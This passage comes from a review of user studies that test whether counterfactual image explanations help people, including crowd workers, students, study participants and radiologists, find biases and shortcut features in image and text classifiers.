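| Classifier | Workers chose "smile" | Workers chose "smile and gender" |
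|---|---|---|
| Biased | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Balanced | 100% | 0% |

If "smile and gender" were the correct answer for the biased classifier, the average accuracy would be 56.25%. Someone who always answered "smile" would get 50%.

The workers may still have described many of the individual images correctly, since the oracle found a gender change in only a minority of them. Singla and colleagues conclude that people detected the bias about as accurately as the oracle did. That conclusion fits the oracle's 12% for added smiles but not its 35% for removed ones. A developer who saw the same images and gave the same answers would usually have missed the bias, even though the question named gender as a possibility.

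According to the paper, the changes for the biased classifier were very gradual and spread over large parts of the face. They were much easier to see when both classifiers' explanations for the same face were side by side. The paper acknowledges that a developer would not normally have an unbiased classifier for comparison.

Even a modest test with people was unusual. By 2021, researchers had published about 100 counterfactual methods for images and other data, but had tested only 21% of them with users. They compared one method with another in a user study in only seven cases.

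### Predicting what a classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its output for a new input. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) used this idea to test five kinds of explanation with 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 answers. One of the two classifiers labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Neither classifier used images, so the results are only indirect evidence about counterfactual images.

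One of the five methods, Decision Boundary, adapts the idea behind xGEMs and ExplainGAN to text and tables. It samples variants of the input without a generator, keeps those that the classifier labels differently, and picks the one with the fewest changed words or table entries. The student then sees the steps from the original to that variant, with the classifier's output at each step.

The study included two tests:

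1. In the forward test, students saw 16 examples with the classifier's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again.
2. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the classifier's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

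The students saw the same examples before and after receiving the explanations, so any improvement should come from the explanations. Hase and Bansal also included equal numbers of correct and incorrect classifications, so that students could not succeed just by giving the true label.

| Data or test | Accuracy before explanations, all students | Change with Decision Boundary, in percentage points |
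|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 62.7% | −1.9 ± 13.3 |
| Census records | 70.7% | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Forward test | 69.7% | −0.9 ± 11.9 |
| Counterfactual test | 63.1% | +2.5 ± 11.6 |

The first two rows combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data. None of the changes is statistically significant, but the 95% margins are wide enough that a useful effect remains possible. LIME, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output, significantly raised accuracy on census records, by 11.3 points.

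A counterfactual may not help people predict a classifier's output in a new case, as an example from a film review shows. The classifier judged a sentence about a "bittersweet" film to be positive. Students had to predict its output after three words were changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". Decision Boundary showed them that a different set of three changes, including "bittersweet" to "sappy", would make the output negative. The students could not easily tell whether both sets of changes would affect the output in the same way. The same difficulty arises with images in which several features change together.

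The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Decision Boundary received average ratings of 3.9 out of 7 for reviews and 4.6 for census records. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the classifier's output more accurately when they had rated an explanation more highly. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. People who find an explanation convincing may therefore have learned no more from it than people who don't.

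### Counterfactual images against a sorted grid

The most direct evidence about images comes from Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* They tested whether counterfactual images help people find biases better than looking at pictures sorted by the classifier's output. They also object to studies in which people only have to name the attribute that is changing, because such studies do not measure what people have learned about the classifier. The objection applies to the second Mechanical Turk task and to StylEx's user study, in which people recognised and named the changing attributes.

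For their own study, they created pictures of two imaginary animals built from eight blocks. A Peeky has one pair of legs shifted inwards along its body, and a Stretchy has them shifted outwards. In a middle range of leg positions, both animals are equally likely. The researchers made Stretchies in this range mostly red and Peekies mostly blue, so the classifier could improve its accuracy by using colour. Block shape also correlated with the animal but gave no extra information in the middle range. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the animal.

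Computer-drawn pictures let the researchers change one attribute, leave everything else the same and record how often the classifier's label changed. They therefore knew how much each attribute mattered to the classifier, which is rarely possible with photographs.

The classifier was an invertible network that converts an image to a list of features $z$ and computes its output as $w^T z + b$. To make a counterfactual image, the explainer adds $\alpha w$ to the features and converts the result back to an image:

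$$x' = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the network that turns an image into features. The step raises the output by exactly $\alpha w^T w$. Because the classifier is invertible, the method needs no separate generator, which could lose details of the image. Few classifiers in practical use are invertible.

The study had 240 participants with academic degrees, in three groups of 80. The researchers excluded people who had misunderstood the task, which left 192 for analysis. One group saw rows of counterfactual images. Another saw a grid of 50 ordinary pictures in five columns, from "very certain" that the animal was a Peeky to "very certain" that it was a Stretchy. Each participant judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

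| Attribute | Labels flipped by changing it alone | Correct answer | Correct with counterfactual images | Correct with sorted grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | Relevant | 100% | 85.9% |
| Colour | 7.1% | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | 2.6% | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | 3.5–3.6% | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% |
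| Average | | | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The difference between the averages is not significant (p = 0.44), but the two methods have different strengths. Counterfactual images helped people find the two attributes that mattered most, including the colour bias, which many people missed in the grid. They also led more people to think that the background mattered. All three differences are significant, although Sixt and colleagues had not planned the comparisons of single attributes.

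On average, participants were correct about the three relevant attributes 90.9% of the time with counterfactual images and 79.4% with the grid. For the two irrelevant attributes, they raised a false alarm 25.0% of the time with counterfactual images and 16.9% with the grid. The improvement may justify the extra false alarms for a developer who can test each suspicion separately, but they are a problem for someone who treats the images as the final answer.

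The false alarms about the background arose because the counterfactual images changed it slightly. A separate network measured this change at 0.045 on average, compared with 0.66 for leg position and 0.44 for colour. Twenty-one participants mentioned the change in their written answers, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. Participants could not tell whether the small change reflected a small influence of the background on the classifier or a flaw in the explanation.

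The correct answers are also less clear-cut than they look in the table. Changing the posture flipped almost as many labels as changing the block shape. Sixt and colleagues count only the shape as relevant because it moved the output in a fairly consistent direction, while posture moved it in random directions. A participant who called posture relevant was wrong about the classifier's general strategy, but posture did sometimes change the label.

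A third group saw concept-based explanations, which highlight image regions that correspond to patterns inside the network. Only 32% of this group's answers were correct, far below chance. Counterfactual images were clearly better than concept-based explanations, but not clearly better than a grid that needs only the classifier's outputs and can be made in minutes.

People who find a bias may not act on it. In the researchers' pilot studies, participants considered a classifier fit for use even though they knew it was biased.

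### Radiologists and false positives

Physicians know far more about their images than crowd workers do, and may recognise a medically meaningless change at once. They also have reason to want more than a heat map. Singla and colleagues point out in their 2021 preprint that fluid in the lungs and fluid around them can both appear in the lower part of the lung, so a heat map may highlight the same area for either.

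Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, tested whether such images help radiologists recognise when a classifier is wrong. Their method, Latent Shift, uses an ordinary autoencoder with encoder $E$ and decoder $D$. It computes the gradient of the classifier's output once and moves the code by several different amounts in that direction:

$$z_\lambda = E(x) + \lambda\, \frac{\partial f(D(z))}{\partial z}, \qquad x'_\lambda = D(z_\lambda)$$

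Latent Shift computes the gradient once, at $z = E(x)$, and moves in a straight line. This makes it simpler and faster than xGEMs, which recomputes the gradient after every step. The decoded images form a short looping video in which the signs of disease fade and return. The researchers chose the range of $\lambda$ so that the classifier's prediction fell by 30% at one end and rose by 5% at the other. A confident prediction can remain positive after a 30% fall, so the video does not always contain a counterfactual image in the strict sense.

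Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, examined 240 chest X-rays that the classifier had labelled positive for one of six conditions. Half of these labels were false positives. The radiologists saw each X-ray twice, once with three traditional heat maps and once with the video and a heat map made from it. Each time, they rated their confidence in the classifier's prediction from 1 to 5.

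A helpful explanation should raise confidence in correct predictions and lower it in incorrect ones. With Latent Shift, radiologists' average confidence in correct predictions rose by 0.15 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.01). Their confidence in false positives also rose, by 0.04 points, though not significantly (p = 0.57), so the gap between the two widened by only 0.11 points. Cohen and colleagues express concern about overconfidence, but note that some of the labels used to identify false positives may be wrong.

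*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) gives further results from the same study. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false positives, widening the gap by 0.40. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, confidence rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03, respectively. These are the two best of six results, each based on 40 ratings of correct predictions and 40 of false positives. With so few ratings, some conditions will look better than others by chance, so a larger study would be needed to tell whether the method works better for masses.

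Both radiologists preferred Latent Shift. One found it more intuitive and called it "the new prediction method", so at least one of them knew which method was being tested. Given what Hase and Bansal found about ratings, such a preference is weak evidence that the method helps.

In *CheXplaining in Style*, Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) also worked with radiologists, who assessed the clinical relevance of chest X-ray explanations made with StylEx. Radiologists are well qualified to judge whether a visible change is a sign of disease, but they cannot determine from medical knowledge whether the classifier uses that sign.

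### Flaws nobody was looking for

In all the controlled tests above, someone had already named the possible flaw. Joshi and colleagues built an oracle for gender, the Mechanical Turk workers had "gender" as one of their two answers, and Sixt and colleagues gave participants a list of five attributes. To test whether the images help people find unknown flaws, researchers would need to plant a bias in a classifier, show people the images and ask them to describe in their own words what the classifier relies on. They would also need a comparison group that sees a sorted grid, and a classifier without the bias to measure how often people report a flaw that isn't there.

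Without such a test, the evidence consists of individual discoveries. The most convincing one is in *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays*, where the classifier sometimes mistook a port (a small device implanted under the skin for giving drugs) for a mass. In the video, the port shrank as the prediction fell, so the radiologist could see that the classifier had not found a mass. A heat map would have marked the same place, but a viewer might have assumed that the classifier had detected a real mass there.

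One of the two radiologists also came to suspect that the classifier sometimes predicted pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, merely because the X-ray showed a chest tube. Doctors use these tubes to drain the air, so a classifier that relies on them detects patients who are already being treated and may miss those who are not. This would be a serious flaw, but it is unclear whether the counterfactual images led to its discovery. The radiologist's comment, in the appendix to Cohen and colleagues' paper, is about the classifier's poor performance on pneumothorax with both kinds of explanation.

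Other evidence supports the suspicion that the classifier relies on the tube to detect pneumothorax. Cohen and colleagues compared the areas each method highlighted with experts' outlines, and calculated the overlap as a share of the combined area. The overlap was between 0.27 and 0.35 for an enlarged heart, depending on the method, but only between 0.01 and 0.03 for pneumothorax, although the classifier was reasonably accurate. The researchers think the images, at 224 by 224 pixels, were too coarse to show the fine edge of the lung, which would leave the tube as a more visible cue.

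Joshi and colleagues also mention in passing that, in the hair-colour experiment, the images for the biased classifier changed the background more than the hair. Nobody had planted a bias towards backgrounds. The classifier may have learned one from its selected training photographs, or the autoencoder may change backgrounds when it changes gender. The researchers did not investigate further, so it is unclear whether they had found a second flaw.

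The expert panel in the 2023 StylEx study of medical images looked for unknown associations on a larger scale, but it could consider only attributes that the generator could draw. Cohen and colleagues measured how much an autoencoder can leave out. Encoding and decoding an X-ray, without any shift, lowered the classifier's output by an average of 0.12 for images with a condition and 0.04 for images without it. The reconstructed images had therefore lost part of what the classifier responds to.

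More recent experiments often do not involve people. Bender and colleagues, for example, used a simulated user in their repair experiments, so the results do not show how many misleading features a real person would recognise. People have also found important biases without any explainer. Sixt and colleagues give the example of Twitter's image-cropping algorithm, whose users noticed from its outputs that it favoured white people.

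One can usually test a suspected flaw without relying on the generator, whatever first raised the suspicion. To test whether the classifier relies on chest tubes to detect a pneumothorax, one could compare its scores for pneumothorax patients with and without a tube, and for patients whose pneumothorax has healed but whose tube is still in place. One could also erase the tube from an X-ray and run the classifier again, as Singla and colleagues did with pacemakers.
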